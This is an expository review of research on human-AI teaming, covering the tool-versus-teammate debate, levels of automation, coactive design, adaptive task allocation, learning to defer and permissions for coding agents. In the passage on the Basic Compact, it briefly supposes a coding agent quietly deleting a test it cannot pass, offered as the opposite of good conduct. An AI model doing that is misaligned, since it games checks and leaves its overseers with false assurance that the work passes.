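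Defenders of teaming reply that team members don't have to be equals. Wei Xu, who has worked with Shneiderman to promote human-centred AI, disagrees with him on this point and argues that an AI system can be a teammate without being a leader. Human teams have captains who can overrule the other members, so a teammate doesn't have to share authority. But a leader's authority is not much use if she can't see what she would need to overrule. The programmer can already overrule the agent, and she still missed most of its decisions.

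The word "tool" can also mislead people. Michael Rayo, an engineer at Ohio State University, warned in the discussion that it hides how much a machine can influence its users' thinking once it interprets information for them. For example, a coding agent's summary affects which changes the programmer examines. Shneiderman directs his objection mainly at designers and doesn't mind if users describe their computers as teammates.

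Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, criticises the vocabulary for another reason. To collaborate is to labour together, so he asks whose labour the machine contributes. With ordinary software the answer is fairly clear. Adobe's programmers get the credit for Photoshop, and designers get the credit for what they make with it. Most AI systems also depend on people who label examples, such as pictures of defective products on an assembly line. Much of this work goes to badly paid people in poorer countries. Sarkar cites a *Time* investigation which found that Kenyan workers earning less than $2 an hour had trained ChatGPT's filters against toxic text, and that many of them had lasting mental health problems. He argues that calling the AI a collaborator gives it credit that belongs to these workers.

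Sarkar holds that the argument still applies to foundation models, even though developers train them largely on unlabelled text, because people wrote that text and did not always consent to this use of it.

He is right that the labour is easy to overlook, but it is just as easy to overlook when people call the system a tool. By his own account, credit for a tool usually goes only to the toolmaker and the user. Developers could pay and credit data workers properly whatever the product is called. The argument also has little to do with control, since the programmer could know who had labelled the training data and still not know what the agent had done to the payment program.

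Sarkar adds that an AI system would have to behave like a human collaborator in all important respects to be called one, a standard that a search dog would not meet. In 2023 he thought AI systems almost certainly did not meet it, partly because language models learned only from text. He expected that to change, and many models now also take in images and video.

### Whether designers should build it as a teammate

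The designers of one rescue robot had it send its operators text messages describing what it "saw". Shneiderman points out that a photograph or video would have given the operators more detail, and sooner. He thinks designers make this kind of mistake when they model their machines on cooperation between people, because they copy human abilities instead of using what computers do better. Nass's experiments on social responses to computers did not test whether people would do better with other kinds of machines.

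As an alternative, Shneiderman points to the da Vinci surgical robot, which lets a surgeon at a console make precise movements inside small body cavities. The robot is valuable because it does something human hands can't, and it doesn't need to act like a second surgeon. NASA's Mars rovers can detect and avoid obstacles by themselves, while dozens of operators on Earth control their systems. He calls such machines "tele-bots" or "supertools".

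The rescue robot is a good argument against making machines imitate people, but a machine can do some of a teammate's work without imitation. Mica Endsley, who led the National Academies study, told McCarthy that her committee debated whether to use the idea of a team at all. The committee chose to use it partly because teams adapt well and their members can back each other up. If the coding agent detects that the programmer is about to approve a change that fails a test, it can highlight the failed test on her screen, which helps her as a colleague would without the agent needing a name, voice or personality.

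Shneiderman could accept the highlighted test as good tool design. The two sides would still disagree about how much the agent should do next without being asked, a question close to the one he and Maes debated in 1997.

Bruni, Freiman and Riddle (2023), in *Beyond the Tool vs. Teammate Debate*, call the debate "quite sterile" for people who build systems. They propose the metaphor of a "sidekick", such as Batman's butler Alfred. Their program for US Army intelligence analysts, also called ALFRED, searches and summarises documents in the background and tries to anticipate what the analyst will need. It takes some initiative, as a teammate would, but one of their design rules is that users can turn this help on or off. They report that the metaphor gave them design ideas they would not otherwise have had, but they leave a comparison with other approaches to later work.

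Experiments offer some evidence for treating machines as teammates. Walliser (2017), in *Social Interactions with Autonomous Agents*, argues that researchers have concentrated on the design of agents and neglected the social side of working with them. From two experiments, he concluded that people get better "teamwork outcomes" when they see the partnership as a team and when they develop it as one. Teamwork outcomes can include how people feel about a partner and behave toward it, so better outcomes don't necessarily mean that the team did the job better. O'Neill and colleagues go further and cite his work as evidence about performance. Developing a partnership also takes more than calling the machine a teammate, and people could practise working with a machine they still called a tool.

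Even a clear gain in performance would not show that people can control the agent. If the agent is usually right, a person who defers to it will do well on most tasks but may still be unable to stop it when it is wrong. To test control, researchers could give two groups the same agent, describing it to one group as a teammate and to the other as a tool. They could have the agent occasionally propose a harmful action and count how often each group noticed and stopped it. In the 1996 experiment, participants who felt they depended on the computer changed their answers more often to match it, which gives some reason to expect that the teammate group would do worse.

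## The view that coordination matters more than autonomy

Shneiderman and Maes disagreed about how much a machine should do without being asked. Other researchers think it matters more how well the machine coordinates its work with everyone else's. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues describe a coworker who can do every task alone but cannot coordinate with other people. They doubt that anything could be more troublesome to a group doing fast, complex work with shifting goals. They think a machine becomes a teammate by managing interdependence well, and that more autonomy can make it a worse teammate.

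### What joint activity requires

The fullest statement of this view is *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004). It begins with people, and uses "joint activity" to mean an extended set of actions they carry out while coordinating with each other. Joint activity has four requirements: an agreement to work together, mutual predictability, mutual directability and common ground.

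They call the agreement a Basic Compact. People rarely state it, but each party accepts that it may have to put off its own goal for a longer-term one, and that it should correct misunderstandings when it finds them. Anyone who means to drop out has to tell the others. For example, a driver rushing somebody to hospital may have a good reason to break the rules of the road, and turns on the hazard lights to warn others not to expect normal driving.

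Mutual predictability matters because people can plan their own actions only if they know roughly what the others will do. Skilled teams learn this by working together, while organisations with high staff turnover rely on written procedures instead. Mutual directability means that team members can redirect one another when conditions or priorities change, and that they respond when redirected.

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share. Klein and colleagues watched an Army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large shared display. Although the display gave them both the same information, the brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed the event, so he called to check.

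In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable machine could fully enter into such an agreement, though they expected that some might eventually be teammates in the limited way a young child or a novice can be. They also wanted agents to "understand" and accept the team's goals, and it is unclear what acceptance would mean for software. Designers can still build the part of the agreement that other people rely on. For example, a coding agent that cannot make a test pass can report this instead of quietly deleting the test.

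### How autonomy can make coordination harder

Klein and colleagues turn these requirements into ten challenges for designers. Several concern how far a machine can govern itself without becoming harder to work with.

An agent that adapts to new circumstances may be more useful but harder for its teammates to predict. If a program keeps adjusting to its operator's working style, the operator may also become reluctant to adjust to the program, since what she learns about it may soon be out of date. Klein and colleagues raise this as a possibility and do not measure how often it happens. It is awkward for Tsamados and colleagues, who want roles to adapt to the agents' self-governance and also want agents to be predictable.

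Directability is the challenge most relevant to control. Klein and colleagues recommend policies, which are limits on an agent's behaviour that people can change while the system is running, without rewriting the agent's code or relying on its cooperation. The programmer could forbid the coding agent to open the customer records, then allow it to read them once she knows where the fault is. This protects the records even if the agent has little self-restraint, but only against actions that somebody thought to forbid.

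People also need to know when to give directions. Klein and colleagues point to the flight management systems of commercial jets, which sometimes leave pilots wondering what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. When ice builds up on a wing, for instance, automation can compensate for the uneven lift without alerting the crew. The crew may learn of the problem only when the automation nears its limit, and then take over too late or unprepared.

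Klein and colleagues want the machine to signal that it is having difficulty before it fails. The usual remedy is an alarm set to go off at a fixed point, but they argue that it tends to sound too early or too late because it ignores the context. Such signals are hard to design because coordination takes time and effort, and keeping both low is another of their challenges. For example, a programmer who gets a message about every edit will probably stop reading the messages.

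For people and agents to direct each other, the agents must also be able to reveal their goals and revise them when the situation changes. Klein and colleagues think people and agents should treat plans as tentative and negotiate changes as they go, whereas planning software traditionally takes a set of goals and produces a supposedly complete plan. An agent must be able to take part when others reconsider the team's overall goal, but it does not have to choose that goal.

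Agents also have to interpret signals from people. People tell each other a great deal by pausing or speeding up, and few agents in 2004 could understand such cues. Klein and colleagues cite Billings and Woods, who argued that people and machines will always differ in their ability to coordinate, which will always make human–machine teams hard to design.

### The dispute over levels of automation

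None of these abilities appears on the ten-level scale. Bradshaw and colleagues think the scale is misleading in other ways, partly because "autonomy" has two everyday meanings. It can mean self-sufficiency, roughly the competence to manage without help, or self-directedness, roughly the latitude to act without outside control.

Designers have to balance a machine's freedom against its abilities. Giving it more freedom than its abilities justify means trusting it too much, while giving it less wastes some of what it can do. NASA did the latter when it had a large team of engineers micromanage its early Mars rovers because failure would have been expensive. Even a machine with the right balance can be hard to work with if it is "strong silent automation", Woods's term for a capable system that fails to communicate what people need to know.

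In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department abandon the debate over definitions of levels of autonomy. It reasoned that a mission consists of many functions, some of them running at the same time, and that people and computers may divide each one differently. Bradshaw and colleagues add further objections:

- The levels treat different kinds of work as equivalent, including taskwork and teamwork.
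- It is not always clear which of two actions is the more autonomous, since a machine can have a lot of freedom and little ability.
- The levels describe how to divide work but not how people and machines can improve each other's performance.
- They give designers too little guidance on what to build.

The task force's objection is partly about misuse of the scale, which it acknowledged people often misinterpret. The four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues introduced in 2000 already allow one system to work at several levels. The last two objections are harder to answer by refining the scale, because a designer could not use even a correct set of levels to work out what information the photographer in a drone crew needs from the pilot.

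David Kaber, who had helped develop an alternative set of levels, defended the approach in a 2018 article. According to Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, he conceded that individual experiments had given conflicting results. But he argued that levels are handy, that they are the best thing human factors researchers can offer designers, and that researchers should be reluctant to discard them without a replacement. He also pointed out that SAE, an engineering society, had adopted levels for automated driving. He proposed describing each level in more detail, including how people are likely to respond to it. For example, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he thought that SAE's level 3, conditional automation, should involve the human more in navigation and in monitoring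 the system.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail will help. They examined an earlier analysis of 18 experiments, which had found that levels of automation predicted people's performance, workload and situation awareness. Only four of the 18 used anyone other than students. They added their own study of licensed nuclear plant operators to those four. With more automation, routine performance was better in one of the five studies, worse in another, and not clearly different in the other three. Five studies are too few to rule out a general pattern, but they are a weak basis for using levels to design a nuclear control room.

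Airlines also had trouble using levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on several airlines that began with rigid definitions of the levels. The airlines found that pilots could combine features such as the autopilot and automatic throttle in ways that did not form a single order, so they changed their policies to let pilots choose whichever combination suited the situation.

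Sheridan, who helped create the original scale, also commented on Kaber's article. EE World quotes his view that a science of dividing functions between people and machines may be unachievable, and that design will remain mostly experience, art and trial and error. Jamieson and Skraaning warn that teamwork, too, could narrow designers' thinking if researchers relied on it alone.

Kaber later recommended using both approaches in a 2019 talk, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*. Designers would use levels early, to identify feasible ways of dividing the work, and then a method called coactive design to work out the details. This seems reasonable if the early division stays open to change. Otherwise designers may settle who does what before they learn how the parties will need to work together.

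### Designing for interdependence

Coactive design comes from Matthew Johnson and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the ten challenges or the criticism of levels. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, lists earlier approaches to making machines more like teammates, including function allocation, supervisory control and adjustable autonomy. Coactive design makes interdependence central. Designers work out how the people and machines will depend on each other, then give the machine the abilities this requires.

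Those abilities fall under three headings: predictability, directability and observability. The first two are as in joint activity. Observability means that others can see what a team member is doing and what state it is in. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) had already called observability and directability the two fundamental characteristics of an automated team player. Their definition of observability included what the machine will do next, which coactive design treats separately as predictability.

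Designers use an Interdependence Analysis table to find out what a particular job needs. They break the job into subtasks and record who can do each one, whether that party can do it alone, and who else can assist. Assistance is required if the subtask is impossible without it, and optional if it makes the work faster or more reliable. The designers then work out what the parties must be able to observe, predict and direct for each kind of assistance to be possible.

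The table below is a simplified example of how an analysis might look for the simulated drone crew, which has a navigator, a pilot and a photographer.

| Subtask | Who can do it | Who can assist | Observe | Predict | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the route to the next target | Navigator | Pilot (optional), by reporting problems with the route | Pilot sees the target and any limits on speed or altitude | Navigator anticipates when the pilot will need them | Pilot can ask for another route |
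| Set altitude and airspeed | Pilot, with help | Photographer (required), by specifying what the camera needs | Photographer sees the planned settings; pilot sees the camera's needs | Photographer knows when the aircraft will reach the settings | Photographer can ask for different settings |
| Photograph the target | Photographer, with help | Pilot (required), by staying near the target | Pilot and navigator see whether the photo is good | Pilot anticipates how long the photographer will need | Photographer can ask the pilot to stay longer |

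If designers wanted software to take the pilot's role, they would use the ten-level scale to decide whether it may change altitude without approval. The table's second row also requires the software, whatever its level, to show the photographer its planned altitude and respond to a request to change it. Software that flew flawlessly but ignored the photographer's requests would leave the crew without usable photographs.

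The table also shows where a crew could recover from a mistake. The navigator can plan a route alone, but a pilot who can see the limits and question the route may catch an error the navigator missed. A designer who only divided the tasks might leave out this check because route planning already belongs to the navigator. But the method depends on knowing the subtasks in advance, which is easier for a drone crew than for a coding agent that people can ask to do almost anything.

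### A synthetic pilot in a drone crew

*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared three kinds of three-member crew, with ten crews of each kind. The first had a software agent as the pilot and two people in the other roles, the second had three inexperienced people, and the third had an experimenter serving as an experienced pilot. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) gives more detail about an experiment with the same design and main results.

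The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the synthetic pilot with ACT-R, a software framework that models human memory, vision and movement. The synthetic pilot controlled the drone's heading, altitude and speed and communicated with its teammates by typed messages. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes, each with 11 or 12 targets. The experienced pilot followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right time, so this condition showed how a crew might perform with a pilot who coordinated well.

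The table gives average results from Cooke and colleagues' report. Higher scores are better, and two experimenters rated coordination from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Synthetic pilot | Inexperienced human pilot | Experienced human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Coordination rating | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
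| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

The crews with a synthetic pilot did about as well on their missions as the inexperienced human crews, since the difference between 293 and 249 was not statistically significant. But the crews with a synthetic pilot were less efficient at each target, and their mission scores fell from the first mission to the last. The crews with an experienced pilot did best on every measure in the table, and their mission scores improved with practice.

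Cooke and colleagues conclude that the crews with a synthetic pilot relied more on "pulling" information, by asking for it, than on "pushing" it to teammates unprompted. The counts support only part of this. These crews gave the fewest status updates and repeated their requests most often, but they asked about each other's status less than the other crews did (about five or six times, compared with 14 to 18 in the other crews' first missions). Unlike the crews with a synthetic pilot, the other crews asked fewer questions as they gained experience, which may mean that they were learning to anticipate each other.

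The synthetic pilot suggests that an agent can pass the autonomy threshold and still coordinate poorly. It flew the drone without waiting for approval, which puts it above level 5 for that part of the job. The best evidence that it had trouble working with people comes from tests before the experiment. In 120 runs with simple software agents as its partners, it scored 889, well above the average inexperienced human pilot, but it scored 608 with human partners. The agent could evidently fly the missions, and much of the difference probably came from working with people.

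Other factors explain some of the difference. During four missions, technical faults stopped the synthetic pilot from interacting with its teammates, and the researchers had to estimate the missing scores. The pilot also could not understand everything people typed, so participants had to follow a template, which hid some of its weaknesses and may have made normal conversation harder. Overall, its crews coordinated no worse than inexperienced people did, although agreement between the two raters on these scores was only fair.

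The human teammates may also have contributed to the problem. *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013) describes an experiment in which the third member of every crew was a person, but some participants were told it was a synthetic agent. In preliminary observations, those participants tended to ignore the supposed agent and write to it tersely. Even a well-designed agent might therefore receive less information than a person in the same role.

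The experiment gives some support to the claim that autonomy is not enough for good teamwork. It cannot show that more autonomy makes a worse teammate, because the synthetic pilot's autonomy was the same in every mission. The experienced pilot's success does not show how much coordination alone helps, because that pilot also flew better. McNeese and colleagues conclude that improving team-level dynamics will require "further advances in autonomy". Bradshaw and colleagues criticise the belief that "all we need is more autonomy", but the two groups may disagree less than these quotations suggest if McNeese and colleagues count the ability to coordinate as part of autonomy.

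### Whether anyone needs a line between tool and teammate

Critics can object that this view lacks a criterion for when a tool becomes a teammate. Shneiderman's example of a digital camera is observable, predictable and directable, and he recommends similar qualities for tools in general. If teamwork requires only these qualities, many ordinary devices are teammates and the word "teammate" adds little.

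Klein and colleagues could answer that their requirements apply to both parties, which would rule out a camera. It does not predict what the photographer will do, notice that she is having difficulty or tell her that it can no longer do its part. A car that detects a drowsy driver and suggests a break is a harder case, because it does a little of this and Klein and colleagues do not specify how much a machine must do to count as a teammate.

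A more practical reply is that designers do not need to draw a line between tools and teammates. Someone building a synthetic pilot has to know whether the photographer can see and change its planned altitude, and calling the pilot a tool or a teammate does not change the answer. On this point, the coordination view and Shneiderman's are closer than their different terms make them seem. They differ mainly over whether the machine should also form expectations about people and act on them.

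Researchers do need a cutoff for which machines count as teammates for some purposes. O'Neill and colleagues needed one to choose the 76 articles they reviewed, and two experiments on "teaming" are hard to compare if one studied a camera and the other a synthetic pilot. For these purposes, the level-5 threshold is more useful than a list of qualities that come in degrees, even though it is based on autonomy, which the coordination view considers secondary.

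Mutual directability also leaves open whose request prevails when teammates disagree, even if they coordinate well. For example, the photographer might ask the synthetic pilot to fly lower, and the pilot might ask her to change the camera settings instead. Bradshaw and colleagues hold that only people are responsible for the consequences and only they decide how much authority to delegate to a machine. People could still let a machine reassign tasks during the work, or keep that authority for themselves.

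## Who reassigns tasks, and on what signal

Designers can avoid the question of who reassigns tasks by dividing the work before it begins and keeping to that division. Most engineers did so until the 1970s. But the best division at the start of a job may not be the best an hour later if the weather has changed or the person is tired.

### Fixed divisions of work

In 1951 Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people and the machines of the time each did better. People were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement. Machines were better at reacting quickly, repeating routine work, calculating and doing many things at once. A designer could use the list to assign each function in a job to whichever did it better.

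Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003) describes two other ways to fix the division of tasks in advance. Designers can automate everything they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, or they can automate a function only when a machine costs less than a worker. With either method, designers don't consider whether the functions left to people add up to a job that anybody can do well.

Fitts's list at least takes people's abilities into account, but critics found it too general. Sheridan pointed out that a designer would need to know how well people and machines perform in the particular setting, and that such data are mostly unavailable. Even an accurate comparison might become inaccurate after the person had worked for several hours or when time was short.

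None of the four ways to permanently divide control of direction and height between pilots and automation would be practical for a whole airliner flight. Pilots usually control both during take-off. They may leave height to the automation during the climb, hand over both for the cruise, and take one back for the descent.

Dynamic allocation lets the division of tasks change during the work. In adaptive allocation the system changes it, and in adaptable allocation the person does. The idea goes back to a US Air Force project at the University of Illinois in 1974, in which Rouse and his colleagues tried to apply artificial intelligence to cockpits. They found that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. Lists like Fitts's did not help. Rouse later recalled asking why a task should belong to only one performer when either could often do it acceptably.

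### The steps of a reassignment

Suppose the coding agent is still trying to repair the payment program and cannot make one test pass. Moving part of the work to the programmer would take five steps:

1. **Sense.** The agent, or software that watches it, registers that the same test has failed three times.
2. **Judge.** A rule treats three failures as a sign that the agent lacks some information.
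3. **Reassign.** The choice between two pricing rules moves to the programmer, while the agent keeps the job of writing tests.
4. **Hand over.** The agent stops editing the pricing code and shows her what it tried and what state it left the files in.
5. **Confirm.** She replies that she will choose the rule, so both sides have a record of who now has the task.

The person and the system can divide these steps between them. In a fully adaptive arrangement, the system senses, judges and reassigns, while in a fully adaptable one the person does all three. The system can also sense and judge, then ask the person to approve the reassignment, which corresponds to level 5 on the ten-level scale.

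The last two steps are easy to neglect. Inagaki describes a car whose cruise control keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. When another car cuts into the gap, the driver may assume that the system has detected it and will brake. If the system is still following the first car, neither the driver nor the system is responding to the car that cut in. The driver needs a display that shows which car the system is following.

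Even a person who knows that the machine has the task may be unable to take it back. In 1994 an Airbus A300-600R crashed at Nagoya, Japan, after its pilot accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. He knew which mode the autopilot was in and decided to land anyway, but he did not follow the right procedure to cancel that mode. When he pushed the nose down, the autopilot countered the push as it would any disturbance, with a stronger command to climb.

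### What can set off a change

A system can look for signs of trouble in the situation, in the person or in its own output. The table compares the main signals.

| Signal | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event | An engine fails | Designers can define it beforehand and detect it easily | It ignores how well this person is coping |
| The person's performance | An operator misses several alarms | It reflects the individual | It arrives only after performance has dropped |
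| Physiological signs | Heart rate, pupil size or brain activity changes | Sensors can record it continuously, even when the person only watches | Equipment can be expensive, intrusive and oversensitive |
| A prediction about the person | A model of the operator forecasts overload | Help can arrive before performance drops | The model may not fit this operator |
| The machine's confidence | A program gives its best answer a 55% chance of being right | It can single out individual cases that need a person | It fails when the machine is confidently wrong |

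The US Navy's Aegis combat system uses events as the signal for reassigning tasks, and has several settings for responding to them. In one, the system prepares a weapon automatically but an operator has to press the fire button. In another, it defends the ship without an operator, because a person might not finish the necessary actions in time.

Researchers on adaptive automation have mostly used signals about the person, because they wanted to regulate workload. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim as keeping people within a band of "proper" workload. Too little work can be as disastrous as too much, because attention slips. The machine's confidence instead shows when the machine needs help. The two signals can conflict. If an operator is overloaded just as the machine becomes unsure, giving the task to either may make things worse.

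A very sensitive trigger can also move a task back and forth too often. In 1995, Scallen, Hancock and Duley switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds and found that very short cycles disrupted performance. Designers can reduce the problem by making the system wait until a signal has lasted for some time, but then help arrives later.

### Giving a task back for ten minutes

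Most adaptive systems take work away from a busy person. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, instead tested whether giving people a short spell of manual work would make them better at monitoring automation.

Participants completed three 30-minute sessions in a flight simulation. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while automation handled the engine task, and they had to detect automation failures. One group took over the engine task for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session, then returned it to the automation. In another group, only participants whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard took over the task. In the control groups, the engine task stayed automated throughout.

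All groups detected few failures during their first 40 minutes with the automation. After the 10 minutes of manual work, both adaptive groups detected significantly more. So people may be able to counter the out-of-the-loop problem without giving up much automation. A programmer might do the same by occasionally writing a fix herself.

The experiment gives less support to the idea that a system must respond to the individual. The group that took over at a fixed time also improved, so a timetable might achieve much of what a trigger does. The sessions totaled only 90 minutes, and an operator who monitors automation for years might need manual work often.

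### Brain signals compared with a button

In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues compared adaptive and adaptable allocation. They ran two experiments with 40 students each and analysed data from 36 in each. The students did several flight-related tasks at once: they kept a circle on a target with a joystick, kept two fuel tanks at the right level, watched for automation failures and tried to remember the readings on other displays. Only the joystick task could switch between manual and automatic control.

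In the first experiment, electrodes on the scalp measured brain activity. A computer calculated an engagement index from the ratio of fast (beta) waves to slower (alpha and theta) waves and updated it every two seconds. The computer used this index to switch the joystick task, with the aim of keeping the student's engagement steady. In the second experiment, students pressed the space bar whenever they wanted 10 seconds of automatic control.

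Each experiment also had a comparison group, in which every student received the same sequence of switches as a student in the main group, regardless of their own brain activity or wishes. Higher numbers in the table are worse.

| Who or what switched the joystick task | Reported workload | Error on the fuel task |
|---|---|---|
| The student's brain activity | 58.6 | 159.8 |
| Comparison group for brain activity | 63.3 | 146.3 |
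| The student, with a button | 73.5 | 182.8 |
| Comparison group for the button | 60.5 | 127.7 |

Workload was 20.3% lower with the brain-based system than with the button, but the two systems did not differ significantly on any measure of performance. Students with the button did significantly worse on the fuel task than their comparison group, and those who pressed it more often also did worse on the joystick task. They may have pressed it because they were struggling, so the pressing did not necessarily cause the errors.

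The brain-based system did not significantly reduce workload compared with switches unrelated to the student's own brain activity, while having students switch with a button raised it. Bailey and colleagues see lower workload as an advantage of brain-based automation, but a simpler explanation is that having to decide when to switch seems to have been the burden, and reading brain activity may have done little to relieve it. In one result that favours the brain signals, students inclined to trust automation too readily knew more about the other displays if they had the brain-based system.

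The students in the button group came from a separate experiment, so chance differences between the samples could also have affected the comparison. A help button that works for only 10 seconds is unusually demanding. Most students left the task automated only about 7% of the time.

### Delegating as a manager does

People would have fewer decisions to make if they could hand over larger tasks. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007), Miller and Parasuraman proposed that people direct machines the way managers delegate to staff, in as much or as little detail as the moment needs. This requires the person and the machine to share a model of how large tasks break down into smaller ones. Miller and Parasuraman based their design on a sports team's playbook, and the user chooses plays much as IMPACT's operator does.

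Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, lists five ways of delegating. The programmer could use any of them with her coding agent:

- **A goal:** stop the program charging customers twice.
- **A plan:** reproduce the fault, write a test for it and then repair it.
- **Something to avoid:** do not change the customer records.
- **Something to include:** run the full set of tests before finishing.
- **A policy:** prefer a small repair to a large one when both would work.

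Miller describes a prototype for planning missions by unmanned combat aircraft. The user selects a play called "Airfield Denial", which is preprogrammed to include an approach, an attack and a departure. The user then has to give a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. After as few as five selections, the software can complete the plan by itself. The user can also specify the aircraft, the formation or the altitude. If the target is too far away for the fuel available, the software reports that the plan won't work.

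*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005), by a team that included Miller and Parasuraman, tested delegation in a simulated game where people supervised up to eight robots trying to capture an opponent's flag. It compared directing the robots with plays, steering them from point to point, and choosing between the two. The results supported the flexible interface, which offered both methods, but winning a game with fixed rules is a limited test of delegation.

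Miller considers a shared language the most important requirement. The aircraft planner met this requirement because its designers had defined every play. The programmer can be less sure that her coding agent will interpret "a small repair" as she does.

### When a model should hand over a case

Machine-learning researchers have studied a kind of adaptive allocation called learning to defer, in which a model either answers each case or passes it to a person. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the ideal rule, which is that the model should hand over a case when the person's answer is more likely to be right than the model's best answer.

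Deciding whether a model should hand a task to a person requires knowing how likely the person is to be right, as well as how confident the model is. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, handing over the task helps when the person would be right 80% of the time and does harm when the person would be right only 50% of the time.

Nobody knows these chances exactly, so Mozannar and Sontag estimate them from past cases that include both the correct answer and the person's answer. They train one part of the system to answer cases and another to decide who should answer. Because they train the two together, the part that answers does not have to be good at cases that will go to the person.

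AKEY factor in the team's accuracy is which cases go to the person. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims to check, 800 routine and 200 unusual. The AI system is right on 92% of routine claims and 60% of unusual ones, while the person is right on 80% of both. The ideal rule would leave the routine claims with the AI and give the unusual ones to the person.

| Arrangement | Share of claims judged correctly |
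|---|---|
| Person alone | 80.0% |
| AI alone | 85.6% |
| Perfect routing | 89.6% |
| Imperfect routing | 86.6% |
| Imperfect routing to a person out of practice | 83.9% |

With imperfect routing, the AI hands over only half of the unusual claims and wrongly hands over a tenth of the routine ones. The person receives 100 unusual and 80 routine claims and gets 144 of the 180 right. The AI gets about 662 of the remaining 720 routine claims right and 60 of the remaining 100 unusual ones. Together they get about 866 right, only 10 more than the AI would alone.

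In the last row, the person is out of practice and is right on only 65% of claims. With the same routing, the person gets 117 of the 180 right, and the team does worse than the AI alone. With these numbers, the person would have to be right about 74% of the time for the team to match the AI alone. Perfect routing would still bring the team to 86.6% with this person, because 65% is better than the AI's 60% on unusual claims.

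The example assumes that the person gets worse. If that happened, a system trained on the person's past answers would keep predicting 80% accuracy until somebody updated its data, so the insurer would have to keep measuring the person's accuracy as well as the model's.

### Whether combinations do better in practice

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, by a fairly small margin of about 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

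These experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, before today's AI agents, so the average is now mainly of historical interest. It is also little help in understanding task allocation, because in most of the experiments a person saw the AI's suggestion and made the final decision on every case. Only three experiments divided the subtasks between the person and the AI in advance.

In a large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, an AI system gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. Normally, two radiologists read every scan. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström et al., 2025) reports results for about 106,000 women. AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under normal screening, and required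 44% fewer readings by radiologists.

The risk score determined how much attention radiologists gave each scan, but radiologists still read every scan. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them, so the trial's results cannot show how much of the benefit came from better allocation and how much from these marks. The trial had no group in which the AI worked alone.

Reviews of teaming research provide broader but weaker evidence for flexible allocation. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) examines 104 studies published between 2015 and 2025 and concludes that teaming works best when, among other things, users can adjust the AI's autonomy and what they delegate as a task moves from one phase to the next. The review did not formally rate the quality of the studies, and only a handful of them focused mainly on autonomy.

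*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 133 papers, many on assigning roles and delegating but few on how teams improve over a long period. Researchers therefore know little about how allocation affects people's skills over time, and the insurance example depends on that effect.

### Allocation with AI agents

Users of AI agents mostly reassign work through permissions and interruptions. A programmer can require her agent to ask before each action, let it proceed without asking, or stop it partway and take over. The agent can also pause to ask her a question.

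In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something looked wrong. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and the figures do not show how many mistakes users missed.

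Some systems let the person and the agent share control more closely. *Magentic-UI* (2025), by Mozannar and colleagues at Microsoft Research, describes one for tasks on the web. The agent proposes a plan, which the person can edit before work starts. During the work, the person can take over the browser and later give it back, and the agent has to ask before taking actions that may be hard to undo.

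The researchers tested the agent on a standard set of questions that require web searches and other tools. Working alone, it answered 30% correctly. With a simulated user who had extra information about each task, it answered 52% correctly, although it asked for help on only about a tenth of the tasks. A few well-chosen requests may therefore improve accuracy considerably. But the simulated user was another language model, which never got tired or distracted, and a real user would often lack the extra information.

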